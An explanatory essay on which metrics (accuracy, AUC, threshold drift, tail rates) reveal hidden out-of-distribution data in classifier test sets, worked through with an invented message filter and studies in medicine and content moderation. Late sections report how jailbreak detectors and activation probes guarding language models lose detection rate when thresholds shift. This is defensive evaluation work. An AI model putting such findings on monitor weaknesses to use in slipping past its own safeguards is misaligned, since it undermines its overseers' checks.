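# Evaluating classifiers under distribution shift: which metrics reveal hidden out-of-distribution data

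## Distribution shift, hidden data and the basic metrics

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier is trained on and the data it is tested or used on. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or X-rays into healthy and diseased. Developers train it on labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct class is already recorded. They then measure how often it is right on labelled examples they kept out of training. The result is a good guide to future performance only if future inputs resemble the test examples. Often they don't, because spammers change their wording, for example, or a hospital buys a new scanner. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observes that machine-learning systems tend to "fail silently" in such cases. A conventional program often stops with an error message when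 it receives an input of the wrong type, but a classifier that receives an unfamiliar input still returns a class.

An example is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Evaluation is hardest when the OOD data are hidden, meaning that they are mixed into a test set or a stream of incoming data without being marked as OOD. A classifier may handle them badly while metrics averaged over all the data barely change. Other metrics change more, and all of them build on a few basic quantities.

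### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most two-class classifiers first compute a score, which rises as the input looks more like the positive class. The positive class is the one the classifier is meant to detect, such as spam or disease. The classifier then predicts positive if the score is above a threshold and negative if it is below.

Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, explains the idea with people's heights. Suppose a classifier uses height as its score to guess whether a person is a man. Men average 178.4 cm with a standard deviation of 7.6 cm, women average 164.7 cm with a standard deviation of 7.1 cm, and both groups' heights are roughly normally distributed. With a threshold of 171 cm, the classifier labels about 83% of the men and 19% of the women as men. Men are the positives here, so 83% is the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of positives labeled positive, and 19% is the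 false-positive rate (FPR), the share of negatives labeled positive.

Accuracy is the share of all examples that the classifier gets right. If p is the proportion of positives in the test set, then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR).

With equal numbers of men and women, the height rule has an accuracy of about 82%. Accuracy can therefore change when the mix of classes changes, even if the classifier treats each class as before. TPR and FPR can't change in this way, because each is calculated from only one class.

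Raising the threshold lowers both rates: the rule mistakes fewer women for men and misses more of the men. The right threshold depends on which mistake is worse, and Beam cites the statistician David Hand's result that choosing a threshold is equivalent to stating how bad one error is relative to the other. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, so that choice can be made later. A classifier that guesses at random flags about the same share of positives as of negatives (20% of each if it flags 20% of all cases), so its curve is the diagonal. A perfect classifier's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top.

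The area under this curve, the AUC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It also equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative. For heights the AUC is 0.906, so a random man is taller than a random woman about nine times in ten. On a finite test set, the AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change the AUC.

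### The kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs and P(y) how common each class is. P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x|y) describes what the inputs of one class look like. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y).

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any difference between the joint distributions of inputs x and labels y in training and testing. They sort shifts by which factor of the joint distribution changes, and choose the factorisation according to the direction of causation. In card fraud, the customer's behaviour determines the label, so they use P(y|x)P(x). In medicine, the disease produces the symptoms, so they use P(x|y)P(y).

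In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues edited the first book on the subject, *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). Amos Storkey's opening chapter gives the example of a model that predicts a person's five-year risk of lung cancer from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes those habits across the population, but the risk associated with a given habit stays the same. The shift is harmless for a model that has captured the true relationship between habits and risk. But a simple model may fit that relationship well only in some regions, as a straight line does when fitted to a curve, and the shift may move the data to where the fit is poor.

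In label shift, also known as prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* describes a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam and used in a mailbox where only 10% is spam. Spam and legitimate email each look the same in both places, so TPR and FPR hold steady, but the user finds a larger share of legitimate email among the flagged messages. A filter with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% flags one legitimate email for every 19 pieces of spam on the balanced data, and nine for every 19 in the real mailbox. The threshold that makes the fewest errors also changes, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate with two bell curves whose shares go from 50:50 to 80:20.

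Concept shift is a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. For example, a neutral word becomes an insult, and moderators remove a comment they would have left alone five years earlier. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen wherever people define a class relative to a frame of reference. Moreno-Torres and colleagues regard concept shift as the hardest of these three kinds. They also list cases in which both factors of the joint distribution change at once, which they consider rarer and, at the time of writing, "impossible to solve".

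New classes can also appear after training. *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the example of sorting texts by topic, where new topics emerge as people's interests change. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) formalizes this: the new class has P(y) = 0 in training and may have P(y) > 0 afterwards. The shares of the old classes may also change, but P(x|y) for each of them stays the same. A classifier that must choose among the old classes will mislabel every example of the new one. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes a lifelike picture of a person on an advertising board, which resembles a pedestrian but belongs to none of the training classes. The classifier should express uncertainty about the picture rather than confidently label it "pedestrian".

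When the classes are "harmful" and "harmless", every message belongs to one of them, so novelty means an unfamiliar kind of message within a familiar class. Storkey calls the general pattern source component shift and suspects that it may be the most common shift of all. The data come from several sources with different characteristics, and the proportions change, as when a retailer buys the same product from several factories and changes how much it orders from each. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes this "sub-population shift" as a change from Σ αᵢ Pᵢ(x, y) to Σ βᵢ Pᵢ(x, y), where Pᵢ is the distribution of source i, and αᵢ and βᵢ are its shares before and after the shift. A source that never appeared in training is the special case where αᵢ = 0.

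Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected half a dozen terms for distribution shift in general, and found one definition of covariate shift that requires P(y|x) to change, while others require it to stay fixed. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains that some researchers reserve "OOD" for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain within the existing ones. In the broad sense, OOD covers any difference in the inputs, the labels or the relationship between them. The narrow sense would exclude the unfamiliar harmless message, which is the kind of example that can go unnoticed in a two-class test set.

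### Known, hidden and later OOD data

How much an evaluator can learn about OOD performance depends on where the OOD examples are and on who knows about them.

Sometimes the whole test set is OOD by design. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers for malicious prompts (inputs meant to make a language model misbehave) on an entire dataset excluded from training. Evaluators usually hold back some examples from each source and train on the rest, so the test examples share their sources' quirks with the training data. When a whole labelled dataset is held out instead, the evaluator knows that every example is OOD, and any ordinary metric on that set measures OOD performance directly.

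A small share of OOD data may instead be mixed into an otherwise familiar test set. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), a study of how to choose inputs for testing neural networks, formally defines a test set as one that may contain both ID and OOD samples. Labels let the evaluator check every answer, so the error count includes any mistakes on hidden OOD examples. But a label records an example's class, not its origin, so the evaluator cannot tell from labels alone which mistakes fell on OOD data, or whether the test set contained any.

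The OOD share may also appear only after deployment, in which case the test labels can't reveal it because the test set contains no OOD examples. The incoming data usually have no labels, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that without them one cannot compute the error on the new data directly. A change in the inputs doesn't by itself show that the classifier is doing worse, since distributions shift constantly in practice and many shifts do little damage. If somebody later labels a sample of the new data, the problem is again one of finding a hidden share in a labelled set.

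The same formula describes a mixed test set and a mixed stream. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) uses it for unlabelled data from deployment:

P_mixed = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out.

Here P_in is the distribution of familiar inputs, P_out is the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and π is the OOD share, the fraction of inputs drawn from P_out. Statisticians call this the Huber contamination model. The evaluator sees samples from P_mixed but generally doesn't know π or which samples came from P_out. A more detailed version splits π into one share for familiar classes in an unfamiliar form and another for new classes.

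### The message filter

We can compare metrics on the same data by inventing a classifier, a message filter that scores messages for harm. Its test set holds 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless messages. The scores of each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless messages and 3.29 for harmful ones. Real scores are rarely so tidy, but *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) calls this "binormal" model by far the most frequently used parametric model of the ROC curve. Readers can also check every figure by hand, apart from the scatter that any real sample would add.

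The threshold is halfway between the means, at 1.645. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the filter passes 4,750 of the harmless messages and wrongly flags 250. By symmetry, it catches 4,750 of the harmful ones and misses 250. TPR and accuracy are both 95%, and FPR is 5%.

The AUC takes one more step, for which *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives a short proof. Draw one harmful and one harmless message at random and subtract the harmless score from the harmful one. The difference of two independent normal variables is again normal. Its mean is the gap between the two means, 3.29, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, 1 + 1 = 2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

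AUC = Φ(3.29 / √2) = Φ(2.33) ≈ 0.99,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The test set contains 5,000 × 5,000 = 25 million pairs of a harmful and a harmless message, and the filter puts all but about 250,000 of them in the right order.

If the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless messages, the threshold must rise to 2.33, where 1% of the harmless curve lies above it. This threshold is 0.96 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so 83% of the harmful curve lies above it. At an FPR of 1%, the filter therefore has a TPR of 83%. It flags 50 harmless messages and catches about 4,160 harmful ones.

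The modified test set differs from the original only in 100 of its 5,000 harmless messages. These 100 come from a source that was not in the filter's training data, and they all score higher than every harmful message. The other 4,900 are familiar, and their scores follow the same bell curve as before.

Something close to this has happened with real classifiers. In June 2020 YouTube briefly blocked Antonio Radić's chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content. YouTube gave no specific reason, but Radić suspected that talk of black against white had triggered the block. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020), in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, later ran two hate-speech classifiers, one trained on Twitter data and the other on data from a white supremacist forum, on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. The Twitter classifier flagged 1.25% of the comments and the forum classifier 0.43%. The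 researchers read 1,000 of the flagged comments and found that 82.4% were not hate speech, 11.9% were, and the rest were unclear. Many of the harmless ones described White's attack or Black's threats on the board, and words such as "black", "white" and "attack" may have triggered the classifiers. Both classifiers let through nearly all the chess comments, so the filter's hidden group is a harsher case than chess talk in general. It corresponds to the wrongly flagged comments, gathered into one batch and given the highest scores.

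The hidden group makes up 1% of the test set, so π = 0.01, and 2% of the harmless class. P(y) is unchanged because half of the messages are still harmful. P(y|x) is also unchanged, because the people who label messages would have called these 100 harmless at any time. P(x) has changed, and so has P(x|y) for the harmless class. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies this combination as pure covariate shift. All 100 messages are correctly labeled "harmless", and the test set doesn't record where they came from.

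## Why accuracy and AUC fall slowly

The accuracy on a mixed test set is the average of the accuracies on its parts, weighted by their sizes. If a share π of the examples is OOD, then

accuracy = (1 − π) × ID accuracy + π × OOD accuracy.

When a fraction π of the test set is OOD, accuracy is lower than on an all-ID test set by π × (ID accuracy − OOD accuracy). The drop is largest when the classifier gets every OOD example wrong, which makes it π × ID accuracy. A group that makes up 1% of the test set therefore lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy alongside average accuracy because the average shows less about differences between groups.

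The AUC doesn't split up so easily, because it compares examples with one another. But it is an average over pairs, as *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* points out, and pairs can be sorted by where their members come from. Let e be the OOD share among the positives and d the OOD share among the negatives. Then

AUC = (1 − e)(1 − d) × AUC(ID, ID) + (1 − e)d × AUC(ID, OOD) + e(1 − d) × AUC(OOD, ID) + ed × AUC(OOD, OOD),

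where the first word in each bracket gives the origin of the positive and the second the origin of the negative. AUC(ID, OOD), for instance, is the chance that a familiar positive scores above an unfamiliar negative. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, derived the formula for groups of people, and *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) writes out the four terms for two groups. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove it for any number of clusters.

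In the worst case, the last three terms are all zero. This happens when the unfamiliar negatives score above everything else and the unfamiliar positives score below everything else. Only (1 − e)(1 − d) × AUC(ID, ID) remains, so the AUC can lose at most a fraction 1 − (1 − e)(1 − d) of its ID value, which is roughly e + d when both shares are small.

### The message filter with a hidden group

The hidden group makes up 1% of all messages and 2% of the harmless ones. The filter still classifies 95% of the 9,900 familiar messages correctly, or 9,405, but it misclassifies all 100 hidden ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.05%. For the AUC, e = 0 and d = 0.02, and no harmful message scores higher than a hidden one, so the AUC is 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.970. A group of this size could hardly lower either metric further.

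An AUC of 0.970 also does not show what went wrong. A filter with no hidden group, whose two bell curves are 2.66 apart instead of 3.29, would have the same AUC. That filter would be slightly worse on every kind of message, while this one works as well as before on most messages and is useless on one kind.

Accuracy and AUC fall further as the hidden group grows. In the table below, the test set always has 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless messages, but hidden messages replace a growing share of the familiar harmless ones.

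| Hidden messages among the harmless | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.990 |
| 100 (2%) | 94.05% | 0.970 |
| 500 (10%) | 90.25% | 0.891 |
| 1,000 (20%) | 85.5% | 0.792 |
| 2,500 (50%) | 71.25% | 0.495 |

The filter is the same in every row and separates familiar messages equally well, but in the last row its AUC is slightly worse than guessing. An operator who tested it at 2% and then took on a large chess site as a customer might learn about the drop in AUC from complaints.

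### Is the drop distinguishable from noise?

An evaluator who had both test sets could trace the lost 0.95 points to the 100 messages that differ. In practice, nobody has a clean copy of a contaminated test set, so evaluators compare two separate samples, such as last month's messages and this month's, and each has its own sampling error.

Suppose each sample has 1,000 messages and the second includes ten hidden ones. An accuracy p measured on n messages has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.69 points for the first sample and 0.75 for the second. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the standard error of a difference between two scores as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 1.02 points. The 0.95-point drop is smaller than that. If the filter were equally accurate on both months' messages, chance alone would produce a gap at least this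 large about 35% of the time.

Detecting the drop in accuracy reliably would take a much larger sample, about 9,000 labelled messages each month. That figure assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm, as in an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

Comparing two models can take fewer labels if both run on the same messages. Even then, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on deciding whether to replace a deployed model, calculates that detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes thousands of labelled examples. The number depends on how often only one model is right. It is about 1,700 if that happens on 5% of examples and about 6,800 if it happens on 20%. These figures assume a lenient test with a false-alarm risk of about 16%, and the usual 5% would roughly double them.

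The AUC does better in this example. With 1,000 messages in each sample, the standard error for the comparison is roughly 0.007, so a drop of 0.02 stands out. The drop is this large because every hidden message outscores every harmful message. The evaluator still needs a clean sample for comparison. If the hidden group was in the test data from the start, the evaluator sees no drop, only an AUC of 0.970, which most people would consider good.

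### Easy examples can raise the AUC

OOD data can be easy to classify. A new source may consist of messages so plainly harmless that the filter scores them below every harmful one, so AUC(ID, OOD) is 1 and the overall AUC rises. If the evaluator adds 9,900 such messages to the contaminated test set, the filter still misclassifies all 100 hidden messages, but the AUC returns to 0.99 and accuracy rises to 97%, which is higher than on the original data.

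*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (Sumpter, 2023) shows the same effect in a simulation. Sumpter mixed 1,000 positives with 1,000 negatives that closely resembled them, then added easy negatives. The AUC was 0.68 with 100 easy negatives, 0.85 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 10,000. The difficult negatives stayed just as difficult, but in the last case ten out of eleven positive-negative pairs included an easy negative. Real data behave the same way. On census records and regions of mammograms, removing the lowest-scoring half of the test negatives lowered the AUC by 0.04 to 0.09.

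A post on the data-science blog EFAVDB illustrates this with one fixed classifier that predicts from a single noisy measurement whether a hidden number is positive. When the hidden numbers are spread widely around zero, the AUC is very high. When they are all close to zero, the same classifier does hardly better than chance. The post concludes that AUCs are useful for comparing models on a common test set, but that an AUC reported alone means little unless the test set resembles the data the model will be used on. I would add that, for hidden OOD data, easy examples reduce the weight in the AUC of the pairs on which two models might differ, even on a common test set.

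Medical researchers call this problem a change in case mix, which occurs when a model developed in one clinic is used in another with different patients. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the effect on the AUC depends on the direction of causation. A diagnostic model infers a disease from its symptoms. If only the frequency of the disease changes (label shift), the AUC stays the same. A prognostic model predicts an outcome from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. If the mix of patient characteristics changes, so does the AUC, even when patients with the same characteristics have the same risk as before. The AUC rises when fewer patients have a risk near 50%, because patients with risks closer to 0% or 100% are easier to rank.

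To test this, van Amsterdam reused a review of prediction models for cardiovascular disease, with 1,170 validation studies of 342 models. As expected, the AUCs of prognostic models varied more from study to study than those of diagnostic models, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models. The argument doesn't depend on this comparison, and it implies that a changed AUC is weak evidence that a prognostic model has become better or worse.

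### Scores that are not comparable across groups

The pooled AUC can also fall when the AUC within each source is intact. Suppose a second source supplies half of the harmful and half of the harmless messages. The filter separates the two classes in this source just as well as before, but scores every message from it 3.29 points too high. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUC within each source is 0.99. Across sources, a familiar harmful message now scores above a harmless one from the new source only half the time, while a harmful message from the new source almost always scores above a familiar harmless one. The pooled AUC is the average of 0.99, 0.99, 0.5 and 1, or 0.87.

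This fall reflects a real failure, because at the old threshold the filter flags 95% of the new source's harmless messages. The pooled AUC shows this failure, but AUCs calculated separately for each source would not. Using a separate threshold for each source would fix the filter if the operator knew which source each message came from.

Kallus and Zhou found that a model's scores were not comparable between races in data on criminal defendants from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They trained the model to give higher scores to people who would not reoffend. Its AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants, which looks like a small advantage for Black defendants. But a Black defendant who did not reoffend scored above a white defendant who committed a violent offence only 60.4% of the time, compared with 81.3% when the races were swapped.

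*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) uses one of these cross-group terms as a separate metric, the AUC on positives from the background data and negatives from a chosen subgroup. For the message filter and its 100 hidden messages, this AUC is zero, the worst possible value. However, the evaluator can calculate it only by knowing which messages form the subgroup, and that is unknown when the data is hidden.

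Pooling can also inflate AUC. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* describes a cancer classifier with an AUC of 0.838 on American exams and 0.892 on British ones, but 0.945 on the two combined. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the American test exams and 31.4% of the British ones, and the model had learned to give British exams higher scores. About 85% of the exams with cancer were British and 90% of the healthy exams were American, so about 77% of the pairs used to compute AUC consisted of a British exam with cancer and a healthy American exam. A model can order many of those pairs correctly by recognising the country.

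A new model trained on equal numbers of cancers and healthy exams from each country had a higher AUC than the earlier model on both the American exams (0.861) and the British ones (0.918), but its pooled AUC was lower (0.920). Choosing between the two models by pooled AUC would therefore have meant picking the one that was worse in both countries.

### When every metric declines together

In all these cases, another calculation on the same labelled data would expose the problem, but that isn't always possible. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated a concept shift with no small group to find. They trained a classifier on a survey of mental health in the technology industry to predict whether a respondent had sought treatment. They then fitted a causal model, a set of equations for how some answers depend on others, to the survey and used it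 to generate artificial respondents.

In the main scenario, people whose mental health interferes with their work become less likely to seek help. The link between interference with work and seeking help weakens in 20 steps to half its original strength. At each step, eight metrics were calculated on 500 generated respondents. From the first step to the last, accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.702 and AUC from 0.847 to 0.743. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.783 to 0.688. The other five metrics fell by 0.07 to 0.11.

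The decline was uneven. With the link 10% weaker, all eight metrics were higher than at the start. With 500 respondents, an accuracy near 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.018, which is larger than the average change per step. An alarm for precision drops of more than five points went off at the sixth step, stopped for the next three, and then stayed on. Tests that compared the inputs with the original survey gave no reliable warning, because the shift changed P(y|x) but not P(x).

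Lafrance and colleagues set 0.7 as the lowest acceptable precision and estimated that the classifier falls below it when the link is about 35% weaker. Over 50 repetitions, the 95% interval ran from 21% to 44%, and they advise treating the estimate as an order of magnitude. A separate analysis with a moving window of 300 respondents found that precision fell by about 0.15 while the TPR stayed stable. This doesn't match the step-by-step figures, where both declined. The respondents are artificial and the equations simple, so the exact numbers matter less than the pattern. When a shift runs through the whole dataset, switching from accuracy to another of these metrics helps the evaluator very little. More labels would help, as would simulating likely shifts before deployment, which the researchers recommend.

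### When average accuracy is the right measure

One can object that a small drop in accuracy is the correct response to a small problem. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state the condition under which this holds. Let a false alarm cost c and a miss 1 − c, and call the average cost per example the regret. If c = ½, then

accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret.

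The hidden group raises the filter's errors from 500 to 595 per 10,000 messages, which lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.05%. If every error does equal harm, accuracy measures the operator's loss exactly. If the group also stays at 1% of the traffic, 94.05% is a fair summary, and an engineer might reasonably spend the week on the 495 errors outside the group.

These conditions require balanced costs, a stable proportion of positives and general agreement on the trade-off, and Flores and colleagues think they rarely hold. Yet when the team used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them, and the AUC was the most common at the third, which specialises in health.

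When there are hidden OOD data, the mix of sources within each class has to stay fixed, as well as the proportion of positives. Half of the messages are harmful in every row of the earlier table, yet accuracy ranges from 95% to 71%. An evaluator can't check the share of a source they don't know exists.

The harm from errors must also add up across messages. A filter that wrongly blocks one message in twenty annoys many people a little. If the same number of errors all fall on one chess forum, the forum may have to close. Adding up the errors as equal harms leaves out that difference.

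This defence of accuracy doesn't apply to the AUC. Flores and colleagues cite David Hand's result that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the AUC corresponds to an average of the regret over many values of c, with weights determined by the classifier's own scores. A different mix of messages changes the spread of scores, which shifts the balance between false alarms and misses in the AUC even though the operator's costs haven't changed.

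## Error rates at a fixed threshold and at the extremes of the scores

Moving every score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged, but it can greatly change the error rates at a fixed threshold. Suppose an app update appends a signature to every message, and all of the message filter's scores rise by one standard deviation. The mean score is now 1 for harmless messages and 4.29 for harmful ones. The distance between the means is unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.99. The threshold of 1.645 is now only 0.645 above the harmless mean, so the FPR rises from 5% to 26%. The TPR also rises, from 95% to 99.6%, but accuracy falls to about 87%. The filter now blocks about 1,300 of the 5,000 harmless messages instead of 250.

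Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, make the point in general form. If f is any strictly increasing function, the scores x and f(x) have identical ROC curves. Every combination of TPR and FPR is still available, but at a different threshold, and in practice somebody has to choose the threshold before the new data arrive. The researchers therefore propose measuring how far the two rates drift between the validation data, which developers use to choose the threshold, and the test data:

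drift = ∫ [(TPR_val(t) − TPR_test(t))² + (FPR_val(t) − FPR_test(t))²] dt.

They write the formula with sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR), which gives the same result. At the filter's threshold, the TPR differs by 4.6 points and the FPR by 21. The integral also includes thresholds that no operator would use, so the drift at the chosen threshold is usually more informative.

Roberts and colleagues also compare the scores using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match another. The distance between the filter's scores for old and new harmless inputs is 1, when it should be close to 0.

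### Thresholds that do not transfer

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in London, where the team ran Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The system's AUC was 0.98 on both older and new mammograms. But the team had chosen the thresholds on images from around 2016, and in late 2023 the system flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. The first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively.

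After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The rate at the second service was still well above the team's limit of two percentage points over the human reader's rate. New equipment may have contributed. In the older data, the system flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. The human readers had also become stricter about whom to recall, so the images don't explain the whole gap.

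Separate thresholds for each device can help. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, they cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* instead aligns the new scores with the old ones. In a simulated software update that sharpened the images, alignment quickly restored the intended balance between missed cases and false alarms. Alignment is risky if the patients have changed too, because a real rise in disease also raises the scores.

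Error rates also depend on which people are used to choose the threshold. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested a threshold chosen on women with cancer aged 55 or under and healthy women over 55. The estimated FPR was between 95% and 160% higher than with a threshold chosen on a representative sample.

Similar failures affect the classifiers that guard language models. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that read a model's internal activations to identify jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get the model to produce content it would normally refuse. The researchers set thresholds to give a 5% FPR on 200 curated instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. The FPR of the main detector, MTK, was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. With only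 200 prompts used to set the threshold, chance could plausibly produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but not 27%. The curated prompts had lower scores than the real ones, so the threshold was too low.

Choosing the threshold on real users' prompts brought the FPR back to about 5%, but on one model, Llama-2, average detection across twelve families of jailbreaks fell from 96.5% to 57%. Much of the original detection rate had come from a threshold that flagged too many harmless prompts.

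An average over many transfers can make the problem look small. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built detectors of rule violations for 20 regulatory domains and tested each one on the other 19. The mean AUC was 0.952 in the detectors' own domains and 0.943 in the others, and accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.0%. A threshold chosen for a 5% FPR had a median FPR of 7% in the new domains, but the 95th percentile was 26–31%. An operator with twenty such transfers should expect an FPR that high in about one of them.

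Reusing a threshold fitted on other data can also change which model ranks first. Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, compared eleven methods for judging whether a generated text is faithful to its source. For each of nine datasets, Opitz fitted the decision rule on the other eight and measured accuracy on the one left out. The method with the highest average AUC came second on accuracy, behind one that had ranked third on AUC. On one set of summaries, FactCC had an AUC of 0.76 but an accuracy of 18%, presumably because nearly all the summaries scored on the same side of the threshold fitted on the other datasets.

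Accuracy could mislead too. On another dataset, the word-overlap measure BLEU had an AUC just below 0.5 but an accuracy of 90%. Three other methods had exactly the same accuracy, so all four probably gave the more common answer every time.

Some thresholds still work on a new dataset. *CARE* (2026) describes a safety layer for medical summaries whose thresholds are meant to keep the rate of omissions below 15%. The rate stayed within this limit in 19 of 20 transfers between datasets and was 15.5% in the other. The thresholds had been cautious enough on the original data to leave room for the error to grow. This caution also made the transferred thresholds inefficient, and the researchers still recommend choosing new ones for each new domain.

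An evaluator can include threshold drift in the main metric. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations, on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted sum of false alarms and misses on validation data, then reported the same sum on test data that they had deliberately made different. A probe whose scores shifted between the two datasets would get a worse result even if its AUC stayed the same.

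### Tail metrics and the budget rule

A tail metric, such as TPR at 1% FPR, fixes one error rate at an extreme value and reports the other. The evaluator can keep a threshold chosen on earlier data or reset it on the test set so that the FPR is exactly 1%. The hidden group of 100 harmless messages affects the metric differently in each case.

If the operator keeps the strict threshold of 2.33, the filter flags 49 of the 4,900 familiar harmless messages and all 100 hidden ones. The FPR triples to about 3%, and the TPR stays at 83%. If the evaluator instead resets the threshold to bring the FPR back to 1%, only 50 harmless messages may score above it. The 100 hidden messages are the highest-scoring harmless ones, so the new threshold has to lie within their range of scores. Every harmful message scores below that threshold, so the TPR drops to zero. The same hidden messages barely changed accuracy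 or the AUC.

To see when such a collapse happens, let d be the hidden share of the negatives and α the FPR budget. At threshold t,

FPR(t) = (1 − d) × FPR_ID(t) + d × FPR_OOD(t).

If the whole hidden group scores above t, then FPR_OOD(t) = 1. Setting the total to α leaves the familiar negatives with an FPR of

FPR_ID(t) = (α − d) / (1 − d).

As d approaches α, this allowance shrinks to zero and the threshold rises. Once d exceeds α, no threshold below the hidden group can meet the budget, so the classifier misses every positive that scores lower than the group. The table shows this for the message filter, with 5,000 harmless messages in each row.

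| Hidden messages among the harmless | Accuracy | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.990 | 83% |
| 25 (0.5%) | 94.8% | 0.985 | 76% |
| 45 (0.9%) | 94.6% | 0.981 | 58% |
| 100 (2%) | 94.05% | 0.970 | 0% |

The hidden messages would lower the TPR less if the threshold allowed a higher FPR. At 5% FPR, the 100 hidden messages account for 100 of the 250 permitted false alarms, and the TPR falls only from 95% to 92%.

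The hidden group must also score above the strict threshold to lower TPR at 1% FPR. Suppose all 100 hidden messages score 2.0. This is above the ordinary threshold of 1.645, so the filter wrongly flags all of them and accuracy is again 94.05%. But it is below the strict threshold, so TPR at 1% FPR stays at 83%. TPR at 5% FPR falls to 92%, so it is worth reporting TPR at more than one FPR.

Now suppose the hidden group is harmful instead, perhaps threats in slang that was absent from the filter's training data. These 100 messages, 2% of the 5,000 harmful ones, score below every harmless message. Accuracy is still 94.05% and the AUC is still 0.970. TPR at 1% FPR falls only from 83% to 82%, because it depends on the top of the score range and these messages are at the bottom.

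FPR at 99% TPR does reveal the hidden group. It is 17% on the original data and rises to 100% when the hidden group is added. At 99% TPR, the filter may miss only 1% of the harmful messages, which is 50 messages here, so it has to catch at least half of the hidden ones. To do that, it must also flag every harmless message.

In general, a tail metric collapses when a hidden group falls in the tail it measures and makes up a larger share of its class than the metric's allowed error rate. A smaller group in that tail worsens the metric less. A group of unfamiliar examples could fall at either end of the scores, so an evaluator needs a metric for each end.

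Researchers already use both kinds. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes that detect when a language model has called a tool incorrectly, gives FPR at 90% TPR as the cost of running a monitor. It averaged about 34% in the later layers of models with 70 billion parameters and 50–60% in models with about 8 billion. (Research on OOD detectors has a similar metric, FPR95, but it measures how well a detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.)

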